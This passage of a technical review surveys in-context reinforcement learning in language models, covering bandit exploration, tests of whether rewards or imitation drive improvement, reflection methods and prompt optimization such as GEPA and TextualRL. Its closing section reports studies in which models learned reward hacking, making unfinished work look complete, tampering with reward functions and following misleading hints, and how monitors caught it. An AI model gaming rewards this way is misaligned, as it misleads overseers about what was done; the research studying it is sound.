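| Correct ones only, with a higher sampling temperature | 15.2%, 64.8% | 9.2%, 83.6% |
| A random tenth of the correct ones, redrawn for each question | 17.2%, 66.0% | 24.6%, 81.4% |

Keeping all the guesses failed mainly because of the wrong ones. A correct guess works like a solved example, but a wrong guess rules out only one of 77 categories and gives the model a bad answer to copy. Even with randomly chosen histories, including the wrong guesses lowered final accuracy on the 77 categories from 66.0% to 45.8%. Monea and colleagues conclude that these models learn poorly from mistakes, except perhaps when they reason about them explicitly.

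Removing the wrong guesses was not enough, because the model still had to come up with correct answers to learn from. A higher temperature made its guesses more varied, but accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly. Redrawing the history for each question also added variety, because language models are sensitive to small changes in their prompts. Progress was generally steadier with this method. The resulting prompt looks like an ordinary few-shot prompt, except that the model produced the examples itself.

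Song and colleagues, by contrast, kept the failed attempts and still saw large gains. Their main tests used stronger models, allowed repeated attempts at the same problem and often scored individual steps, all of which make a failed attempt much more informative. A bandit also needs more deliberate exploration than a puzzle, because one lucky payout can make a poor lever look good. With a puzzle, an exact check can confirm a correct solution immediately.

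### Greediness and the gap between knowing and doing

In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how these failures arise in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The most common failure was greediness, in which a model tries a few levers and settles on the best of them. With ten levers and 50 pulls, the two larger models tried about 65% of the levers on average when they reasoned before each pull, and the smallest tried 40%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Most of their exploration took place in the first ten pulls.

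The smallest model also had a frequency bias: it repeated the most common action in its context, even when that action produced low rewards. In histories built to test this, it chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from training on text, where a model learns to continue patterns. This is a serious problem for in-context RL, because a context full of the same failed action makes the model more likely to choose it again.

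The largest model had a different problem. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to each lever's average reward. The bonus is larger for levers with fewer pulls, which encourages exploration. The model identified the right lever in 87% of its written calculations. But in 58% of those cases it chose the best lever it had already tried, and in only 21% it chose the one UCB recommended. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

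They then fine-tuned the two smaller models with RL on the models' own reasoning, and both earned more on new bandits. With ten levers, the share of levers the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When its history contained little repetition, the share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%, although the bias toward copying remained strong in more repetitive histories. A bonus reward for each untried lever raised the share of levers it tried from about 50% to 70%, but exploration remained worse than UCB's.

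This was standard RL fine-tuning, which rewards exploration only if it leads to more reward within the episode. Exploration could do so here because all 50 pulls belonged to one episode.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models do better than those in the 2024 studies on some of the same problems. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a three-lever bandit and a summary of the average rewards. When the levers had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB. On a scale from 0 for always choosing the best lever to 1 for always choosing the worst, their regret was 0.15 and 0.16, UCB's was 0.15, and OLMo 3.1's was 0.29.

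Misleading lever names undid much of this. When the worst lever was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to 0.79 and Gemini's to 0.27. The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the levers stayed the same. Both effects occur because the models process names and numbers as ordinary language, with meanings learned in training, whereas a bandit algorithm such as UCB does not use the names.

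Models still struggle with larger search spaces. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that models choose well from past results in small bandit problems but do worse as the problems grow, and that reasoning models do better than others. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built tasks with tempting but poor solutions near the start. In one, the model searches a tree where some branches start with high rewards but then stop improving, while better branches start low. With 36 queries, GPT-5 without its reasoning mode reached 58% of the maximum reward, while a search program of a few lines reached 94%.

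Splitting a fixed number of queries between several independent runs improved the models' results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot help an ideal searcher on these tasks. The models apparently got stuck on what they had found early in a single run, and restarting with an empty context helped them move on. Replacing the full history with a summary from time to time also helped.

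Some frontier models do explore thoroughly when that is all they have to do. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore three environments for up to 100 steps before learning their task. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the checkpoints on average, and exploring first raised its success rate on the later tasks by 8.6 percentage points. GPT-4.1 reached 49.3% and gained 2.0 points, though its success rate fell slightly in one environment. That drop fits the paper's warning that shallow or repetitive exploration can fill the context with unhelpful material.

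Retrying after failure also works for recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, the models learned whether each answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, received a partial score. In the other, they learned only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks. Knowing whether an answer was correct mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The researchers had to stop runs in which a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

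More detailed feedback can produce larger gains. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with sequences in which models read feedback on their earlier failures. On 28 specialised reasoning tasks, no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with written criticism. Criticism gives a model far more information than a score does, so the result is weak evidence about learning from rewards alone.

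Yen and colleagues also found that models differ greatly in how well they use feedback. On a set of programming problems, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 percentage points apart after five independent attempts. When the models could see which tests their programs had failed, the gap grew to 51.7 points. Some models resubmitted a failed answer unchanged, while others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke something that had worked before.

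## Whether the reward in the prompt drives the gain

When a frozen model improves as attempts and their rewards build up in its prompt, it may be learning from the rewards or from the attempts alone. An experimenter can separate the two by keeping every attempt word for word and changing only the rewards. A model that does something like RL should move towards whatever has a high reward, even if that reward is false, while a model that imitates the attempts should behave much the same whatever the rewards are.

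Kwon and colleagues tested true, false and missing rewards and found that all three led to almost the same improvement. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that their ICRL prompting did worse without rewards.

### The same test on worked examples

Kwon and colleagues took the idea from research on few-shot prompting. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 worked examples in the prompt and replaced the correct answers with random ones from the same set of options. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, this lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes often had a larger effect. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as answers lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the answer directly. The examples apparently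 helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the format.

Later work found that this depends on the model. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in two-way classification tasks, so that a favourable review was marked "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the correct answer. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the false labels. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, made models less able to follow reversed labels. The small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) matched reversed labels on only about 52% of film reviews, close to chance.

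A reward is a different kind of label because it judges the model's own attempt instead of supplying an answer. Kwon and colleagues tested whether models treat the two kinds alike.

### True, flipped, random and missing rewards

They used three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short Python programming tasks, with the share of tests passed as the reward. ScienceWorld is the set of science tasks in a text environment that Song and colleagues also used. The prompt showed earlier attempts with their true rewards, with random rewards, with no rewards or with flipped rewards:

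$$r_{\text{flipped}} = r_{\max} - r + r_{\min}$$

A program that passed 80% of its tests would thus appear with a reward of 0.2.

In the first experiment, Qwen3.5-9B attempted each programming task 50 times and each ScienceWorld task 10 times, and its attempts accumulated in memory. The experiment used 40 tasks per benchmark and three runs per task. All four versions, with true, random, missing or flipped rewards, did better than independent attempts with an empty context. Random and missing rewards worked about as well as true ones, and flipped rewards did slightly worse on the programming tasks.

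These results do not rule out a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, final scores were 3.7 points higher with true rewards than with none, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −5.6 to 13.0 points. On ScienceWorld, the difference was 2.0 points, with an interval from −6.7 to 10.6. Kwon and colleagues therefore describe the conditions as indistinguishable and do not claim that the effect is zero.

In the first experiment, a false reward could change the model's next attempt, which then entered the memory, so the four versions soon had different attempts in memory. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore drew five independent attempts per task and showed the same five under every kind of label. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 task-model pairs.

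| Group | Rule | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | True rewards did not beat an empty context | 213 (59.2%) |
| Improvement regardless of reward | True rewards beat an empty context, but not both random and flipped rewards | 133 (36.9%) |
| Reward-sensitive | True rewards beat an empty context, random rewards and flipped rewards | 14 (3.9%) |

The figure of 14 in 360 is less decisive than it looks, because the 360 pairs include the first group, which had no gain to explain. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights failed to improve on 27 of 30 HumanEval+ tasks, while GPT-5 mini failed to improve on only 7. Excluding the first group leaves 147 pairs.

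Even among those, the count is hard to interpret. If labels had no effect and scores never tied, true rewards would still beat both random and flipped rewards by chance at least a third of the time, or in about 49 pairs. The actual count is far lower, most likely because of ties. When a model solves a task under every label, true rewards cannot score higher, so the rule puts that pair in the second group even though it cannot show whether the model uses rewards. The rules also don't allow for noise, so one lucky program can move a pair from one group to another. When Kwon and colleagues applied the same rules to the first experiment, reward-sensitive tasks made up half of the improvement on MBPP+.

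### How much a label changes repetition

A more sensitive measurement looks at how likely the model is to write an earlier attempt again. If $\tau^*$ is one of ten attempts in a memory $M$, $q$ is the task and $m$ is the instruction, the effect of showing that attempt is

$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, m, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, m, M \setminus \{\tau^*\})$$

The second term is the log-probability of the same attempt when the prompt shows only the other nine. Kwon and colleagues averaged both terms per token and computed the difference for the attempts with the lowest and highest rewards. They also sampled 500 new programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt. They ran these tests with Qwen3.5-9B on the programming tasks.

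| Prompt | Worst attempt: change in log-probability | Best attempt: change in log-probability | Worst attempt: repeated in | Best attempt: repeated in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

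An increase of 0.416 means that including the worst attempt in the prompt made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as likely, on average. Keeping failures in the prompt therefore makes an agent more likely to repeat them.

The labels affect repetition in the direction RL would predict. A high reward makes it more likely and a low one makes it less likely, but the label matters much less than the attempt itself. Adding a reward where none was shown changed the log-probability by at most 0.058, or about 14% of 0.416. This comparison is the least favourable to the reward. Flipping the true label changed the log-probability for the worst attempt by 0.114, or about 27% of 0.416.

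When the prompt included all ten attempts with their true rewards, 30.5% of new programs matched one of those attempts, compared with 16.3% when the model saw only the task. Setting every reward to 0 lowered the share only to about 27%, and telling the model to try a different direction left it at about 30%. Reflexion, which replaces the attempts with written advice, brought it below 12%.

Position had a larger effect. When the best attempt came last in the prompt, the model repeated it in 13.2% of new programs (14.9% in a second table of results), up from 3.0%. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that arrangement matters more than reward. But moving the worst attempt to the end raised its repetition rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%. So the model distinguished good programs from bad ones, either from the rewards or from the code itself. Putting the best attempt last with a false low reward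 would show which it used, but the study does not include that test.

### What the attempts contribute

If rewards add so little, the attempts themselves must account for most of the gain. To find out how they help, Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B fixed memories of ten attempts from different sources and damaged some of them. The ScienceWorld scores are negative because an action that ruins the task can bring a 100-point penalty.

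| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+, mean reward | ScienceWorld, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts accumulated over a full run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, with the middle parts shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, spliced with other attempts | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a token that breaks the program | 0.242 | Not applicable |
| Attempts at another task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
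| Random valid actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

The first two rows fit poorly with the view that the model learns by RL. If it did, its later attempts should have been better material than independent first tries, but they were no better.

The damaged attempts worked as well as the intact ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of an attempt rather than its meaning. That conclusion is too strong, because much of the meaning survives the damage. A program with one stray token is still almost entirely readable. Shuffling a ScienceWorld record keeps each action next to its result, so the agent can still learn which actions work. Shuffling would do more harm in the maze, because "right, wall" is of little use to an agent that does not know which square it was on.

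Filling the agent's memory with attempts at other tasks halved the mean reward on MBPP+. On ScienceWorld, such attempts were about as useful as the agent's own history, probably because the tasks share rooms, objects and commands. The comparison also lacks a run with an empty memory, so we can't tell whether attempts at the right task helped or attempts at the wrong one hurt.

A model can improve by imitating its earlier attempts, without any reward, if it is better at recognising good code than at writing it. Copying whole attempts would bring no improvement, but with several in view, the model can pick out the parts that look right and combine them. Imitation can also repeat mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents tend to follow stored records, including faulty ones, and then store the results, which spreads the errors to later tasks.

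### Why other experiments find that rewards matter

Monea and colleagues ran a similar test on models that sorted customers' questions into categories, and got nearly the opposite result. When they removed or inverted the feedback on earlier guesses, accuracy barely rose above its starting level. With feedback, the models learned even when meaningless strings replaced the category names. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on the set with 150 categories. The researchers saw no improvement on such tasks without rewards.

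Part of this contrast comes from whether a program or the model uses the reward. In their best methods, a program reads the feedback first and keeps only the correct guesses, so the model could learn by imitation alone. Kwon and colleagues also found that choosing the attempts with the highest rewards for the prompt worked better than choosing those with the lowest. A reward can thus be useful as a filter even if the model ignores it. But filtering does not explain all the results, because one method of Monea and colleagues still learned, though less well, with both right and wrong guesses in the prompt, where the model needed the labels to tell them apart.

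The evidence from Song and colleagues is less direct. In one test, they set every reward to 0, which marks every attempt as a failure instead of removing the reward information. In another, they removed the rewards but also told the model to write something different each time. Neither test shows what happens with random or flipped rewards.

Several differences between the studies could explain the rest of the disagreement:

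- **Task.** A model can often judge a Python program by reading it, so a test score adds little. When Song and colleagues asked for the abstracts of unseen papers, the score was the model's main guide. The meaningless category names are similar.
- **Form of the reward.** Monea and colleagues gave feedback in words. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words from "failure" to "success", flipped rewards did noticeably worse than true ones. With numbers, the two had been indistinguishable. Song and colleagues used numbers, but in ScienceWorld and the Game of 24 they put them next to individual steps, which makes them more informative than one total.
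- **Room to think.** In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues asked for a single action without explanation and allowed 32 tokens. When Qwen3.5-9B wrote a short thought before a programming answer, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of new programs and the worst in 1.3%, a much wider gap than without the thought. On the other hand, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini ran with a medium thinking budget, and together they had only 4 reward-sensitive pairs out of 120.
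- **Length of history.** Song and colleagues showed as many attempts as would fit, and their results got worse with only three. Kwon and colleagues never showed more than ten different attempts.
- **Model size.** The open models in the reward tests had 4 to 9 billion weights, and the others were small or mid-range commercial models. The results on flipped labels suggest that larger ones might pay more attention to rewards. Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion weights.

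Instructions are a weaker explanation, because the rewards made little difference in ScienceWorld even though the prompt included instructions to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid those with low ones.

Whether the reward drives the gain probably depends mostly on the task. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of six models in the study of programming tasks, where only 4 of the 60 results were reward-sensitive. In the bandit experiments of Austin and colleagues, the same model did about as well as a standard algorithm when the levers had meaningless names. It saw average rewards instead of raw attempts, which made the problem easier, but only the rewards indicated which lever was best, so the model must have used them.

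This also limits what flipping a reward label can reveal about whether an agent learns from rewards. In the maze, the record of a successful attempt already shows that the agent found the key and left through the exit. If someone changes the reward from 1 to 0, a sensible agent may still follow that route, because the rest of the record contradicts the label. Ignoring the false reward does not prove that the agent cannot learn from rewards.

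### When only the reward reveals the answer

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLRLA*, built a cleaner test for a robot arm, in which the reward is the only clue to the correct action. A green plate, a yellow plate and a power adapter lie on a table. The robot receives the instruction to put the adapter "into the plate", which doesn't specify which colour is the target. It earns 1 for the target plate and 0 for anything else, and it keeps its history across episodes.

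Suppose that the robot always gets the adapter into the plate it chooses and that each colour is the target half the time. Its first attempt succeeds 50% of the time. Its success rate stays at 50% if it ignores its history or if it copies its last attempt, because copying repeats failures as well as successes. If it uses the reward, it keeps its choice after a 1, switches after a 0, and succeeds every time from the second episode on. Imitation and learning from reward would therefore produce different actions after a failure, whereas in the programming tasks they would often produce the same program.

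Across 44 runs, the robot's success rate rose after the first episode, once it had received a reward. Copying alone would not produce that rise, but better handling of the adapter could explain some of it. In a separate task with no hidden target, the same kind of system's success rate with a starfruit rose from 26.7% to 66.7% over four episodes. Shi and colleagues do not report running the plate task with false or missing rewards, a test that would settle whether the reward drives the gain. On 12 simulated tasks, their system succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a method that received no rewards, but the two also differed in design.

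The robot's weights stayed fixed during these tests, but earlier training had taught it what a reward means. The researchers took 169 successful demonstrations, roughly half for each plate, and joined them into series. They also made pairs of series in which the same first attempt received opposite rewards. The series continued with the same colour after a reward of 1 and switched to the other colour after a 0. The system learned to predict the demonstrated actions, which it could do correctly only by reading the reward.

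The design of the training data seems crucial. One model that Min and colleagues tested was trained specifically for in-context learning and was even less sensitive to random labels than the others, losing at most 0.9 points. Its training tasks apparently let it do well without using the relation between inputs and labels. By contrast, *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols, whose meanings don't help a model guess the right label. This made models better at following flipped labels, although the training data contained none.

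The plate experiment is thus evidence that a model can learn to use rewards in context when its training requires it, but it does not show that an ordinary language model does so from a prompt. Kwon and colleagues exclude from their conclusions both models trained this way and methods that turn attempts into reflections.

A text version of the plate task would test frozen language models directly. The maze could have two unlocked exits, only one of which gives a reward, chosen at random for each maze. The experimenter would show the model one attempt that left through the east exit, labelled with a reward of 1 in half of the prompts and 0 in the other half. A model that imitates the attempt would go east in both cases, while a model that learns from the reward would try the other exit after a 0.

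## Turning experience into reflections and instructions

Kwon and colleagues found that a frozen model copied its old attempts far less when the prompt contained written advice instead of the attempts themselves. In several methods that use this idea, a model reads what happened and writes down what to do differently, and only that text goes into later prompts. The text can be a note about one task or a set of instructions for many tasks.

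### Notes for the next attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses three roles. An actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model reads the attempt and its score and writes a reflection. The actor then retries the task with the latest reflections, usually one to three, in its prompt.

On its third attempt at the maze, the agent found the exit, then the key, and ran out of moves on the way back. A useful reflection would be "The key is two squares below the start and the exit is in the east wall, third row. Fetch the key first." Unlike the reward of 0, this includes a judgment about what went wrong. But it replaces the record of the 20 moves, so if the model miscounted a square, it can't check the note against the original moves on the next attempt.

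Shinn and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3 on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. The evaluator was a simple rule that made the agent stop, reflect and start over if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 tasks within 12 attempts. An agent that restarted without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

The Reflexion paper also compared reflections with raw history on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Reflections improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its most recent attempt. In Song and colleagues' Game of 24 test, raw attempts did better than Reflexion, probably in large part because the prompt held up to 50 attempts instead of one.

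The HotpotQA agent retried only questions it had answered wrongly, so its score could not fall. The agents without reflections or history also retried only their wrong answers, but they corrected none of them.

### Instructions for many tasks

A rule such as "do not repeat a move that has just hit a wall" could help in every maze, unlike a note about where the key is in one of them. To learn such rules, a program edits one shared text based on attempts at many training tasks. The program then stops editing the text, and the agent uses it on new tasks.

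This is in-context RL while the program is editing the text. Once the text is final, it works like any other prompt, and the agent learns nothing more from its attempts at the new tasks. The same is true of a model after standard RL fine-tuning.

A shared text can also get worse as it is updated. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which collects lessons in a detailed "playbook", describes two ways this happens. One is brevity bias, where repeated optimization shortens the text to generic advice. The other is context collapse, where a model that has to rewrite the whole text at every step compresses it into a much shorter summary, and performance drops sharply. Limiting each update to a few small edits reduces the risk of collapse.

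### How TextualRL edits a shared text

Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *TextualRL*, treat the shared text $C$ as the thing to optimize:

$$\max_{C} J(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the agent's trajectory, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Standard RL fine-tuning also maximizes expected reward, but it does so by changing $\theta$. There is no gradient for changing a text, so a second language model, the optimizer, proposes edits. One step goes like this:

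1. The agent attempts up to 40 training tasks, four times each, with the current text in its prompt.
2. For each task with mixed results, the optimizer looks for the earliest point where successes and failures diverge, and proposes at most one rule. It pools tasks where every attempt succeeded and looks for a shared habit worth keeping. It does the same with tasks where every attempt failed, looking for a shared mistake.
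3. The optimizer also writes "evidence cards", short records of what happened under which conditions, each with a quotation from an attempt. It can write a card even when it proposes no edit.
4. It merges the proposals and checks them against the cards from all the tasks. It may keep a rule, restrict it to certain conditions or rewrite it.
5. The program applies a few edits, at most four in early steps and two in later ones, and tests the new text on held-out validation tasks. It keeps the new text only if the success rate there beats the recorded score.

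TextualRL adopts GRPO's groups of attempts but, unlike GRPO, can also use a task on which every attempt fails. The optimizer can propose a repair, but those failures don't show whether it works.

In one update for SearchQA, a set of trivia questions with search results, the proposed rules called for shorter answers, such as only a person's surname. But a card from another group recorded a success with the full title "Dalai Lama". In the step 4 review, the optimizer dropped the surname rule and added an exception for names and titles. Test accuracy was 81.6% before the update, 82.1% with the unreviewed rules and 82.7% with the reviewed ones.

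The table shows average test scores across six benchmarks, including SearchQA, spreadsheet editing, document questions and ALFWorld. SkillOpt, the strongest competitor, also edits instructions and checks them on validation tasks, but it does not group attempts by task.

| Instructions in the prompt | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic prompt | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| Written by people | 73.7% | 56.1% |
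| Written once by a language model | 66.5% | 57.3% |
| GEPA | 73.4% | 62.9% |
| SkillOpt | 82.3% | 67.8% |
| TextualRL | 83.2% | 71.0% |

TextualRL's gain of 24.4 points for GPT-5.5 shows how much good instructions can help, but little of that gain is specific to this method. Instructions written by people already provide about 15 of those points, and TextualRL's lead over SkillOpt is only 0.9 points, based on one optimization run per benchmark. Its lead of 3.2 points with Qwen3.8-27B is better supported, because it held up in three repeated runs. However, TextualRL used two to three times as many tokens as SkillOpt during optimization on five of the six benchmarks.

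GPT-5.5 was the optimizer for both models, so Qwen might have improved only because a stronger model edited its instructions. But Qwen still averaged 69.7% when it edited its own instructions. Its average fell by 2.5 points when it made one attempt per task instead of several, and by 2.7 points when the edits weren't reviewed.

Huai and colleagues compare TextualRL only with other ways of writing instructions, so their results don't show whether written instructions can do better than weight updates.

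### GEPA against GRPO

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts and revises one at a time. It runs the chosen prompt on a few training tasks. A reflection model then reads the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one validation task, rather than always revising the one with the best average. This preserves different strategies, which matters because prompt search can be as greedy as a language model on a bandit problem. In a test on four benchmarks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, while always revising the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

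The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA had far fewer.

| Benchmark | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
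| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, though only barely on LiveBench-Math. GRPO was clearly better on the sixth, AIME. GEPA also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, but there was no GRPO run with that model.

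Agrawal and colleagues say GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts and GRPO used 24,000. But nobody could have known at that point that GEPA would find nothing better, and its full run took 3,593 attempts, about 7 times fewer than GRPO. Across all the benchmarks, GEPA's full runs used between 3 and 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO. Most of GEPA's attempts went into scoring prompts on the validation set rather than writing new ones.

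The two methods also differed in the feedback they used, as well as in where they stored what they learned. GEPA's reflection model could use written feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria, while GRPO received only a number. GRPO also learned surprisingly little on some tasks, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench, so it is unclear whether weight updates are worse in general or whether this GRPO training was too short or poorly tuned.

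### Later results and what the budgets count

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later study with some of the same researchers, found the opposite ranking. With the same base model, Qwen3-8B, RL did better than GEPA on two other tests: CodeIO, where the task is to give the output of programs, and a hard version of HoVer.

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
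| Base model | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| RL alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then RL | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and RL in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Longer training is a likely reason for the reversal. RL used 256 attempts per update and had made about 280,000 attempts by the CodeIO comparison, over ten times as many as GRPO made in the earlier study. The tasks and the RL algorithm also differed, so this is not a direct replication. Still, both results fit a pattern in which revising a text raises scores quickly and then levels off, while updating weights is slower but eventually reaches a higher score.

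*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared GEPA with RL in three environments and found results in line with this. RL needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA, but in two of the environments no prompt fully matched RL's score.

Updating prompts and updating weights can also help each other. Tiwari and colleagues tested a task of finding a path through a graph, which the base model almost never solved. RL alone stayed near zero for about 250 updates because it had almost no successes to learn from. When they alternated RL with GEPA, rewards began to rise after about 50 updates. The feedback showed where each path had failed, so the reflection model could learn from failures. Its prompts then produced the first successes for RL to reinforce.

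The timing of prompt optimization also mattered. Optimizing the prompt once before RL did no better than RL alone, even when GEPA had as large a budget as in the alternating version. The best prompt apparently depends on the current weights. In a separate evaluation on HoVer-hard, the weights from alternating training scored 21.2% with prompts optimized for them but only 17.9% with a prompt optimized for the base model.

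Efficiency claims are hard to compare because the studies count different things. *P²O*, which also combines GEPA with GRPO, has the most inclusive count.

| Study | Attempts or calls for the text | Attempts or calls for RL | Are reflection calls included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1,839 to 7,051 per benchmark, with validation | 24,000 per benchmark | No |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 92 to 123 per RL update, with validation | 256 or 512 per update | No, listed separately (about one to three per update) |
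| *P²O* (2026) | Two per training task in each pass, with validation | Six per training task, or eight for GRPO alone | Yes |
| Biddulph and Carroll | Calls to the acting model | 20 to 160 times as many calls | No |

Even the count in *P²O* does not measure cost, because a call to a large reflection model can cost much more than an attempt by a small agent. On CodeIO, alternating GEPA with RL took twice as long per update as RL alone but needed only a third as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

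An optimized prompt can also raise a score partly by correcting the form of the answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to give only the final answer, in the form the checker expected, such as an exact value instead of a decimal. Some of the gain therefore came from answers that had been nearly right before. The result is from a single optimization run, so another run might produce a better or worse prompt.

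### Learning to satisfy the score

Matching an answer format is harmless, but the same process can teach an agent to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. Suppose the maze program gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent's last message said that it had left the maze. An agent making independent attempts might never discover this, but discovery becomes much more likely if the agent has to reflect on why it earned 0 for honestly reporting that it was still in the maze.

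*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four OpenAI models on tasks where a model could earn a high reward only by gaming the task. After each attempt with a low reward, the model had to reflect on how to do better. In one task, the reward depended on making unfinished work look complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 independent attempts, but it did in 2% of the series of attempts with reflection. Among the other three models, the rate rose from almost zero to as much as 97%.

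These rates do not show how common gaming is in ordinary use, because the tasks left no honest way to succeed. Reflection also had limits, since without fine-tuning, neither of the two models tested on the most extreme task managed to change its own reward function.

Fine-tuning can also carry gaming that a model discovers in context into its weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts from series with reflection, and in two of three runs the resulting model tampered with its reward function in rare cases. This never happened after fine-tuning on successful single attempts, but with so few runs, the difference is only suggestive.

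A shared text can spread the same behavior to every task that uses it. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA with deliberately flawed rewards. In one environment, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint. With the best prompt for each kind of hint, the model followed the hint at least 94% of the time. It scored between 0.86 and 0.90 under the flawed reward, but only about 0.4 for correct answers. Because the models seemed reluctant to suggest such exploits, most runs explicitly asked the optimizer to look for them. Ordinary prompt optimization would probably find fewer.

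Text has one safety advantage over weights because people can read and edit it. The prompts that caused frequent gaming usually described the strategy openly, and a monitoring model detected it more reliably in those prompts than in the written reasoning of models trained with RL. Deleting the instructions to game the task reduced gaming and improved performance on the real task. But the exploits in these tests were simple, and in rare cases a prompt led to gaming without describing it.

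Held-out validation did not stop any of this, because the validation tasks used the same flawed reward. Validation can reject a rule that fits only the training tasks, such as a route through one particular maze. But a rule that exploits the reward works just as well on new tasks, so validation will favor it. Detecting such a rule requires a different measure of success or a person who reads the rule.

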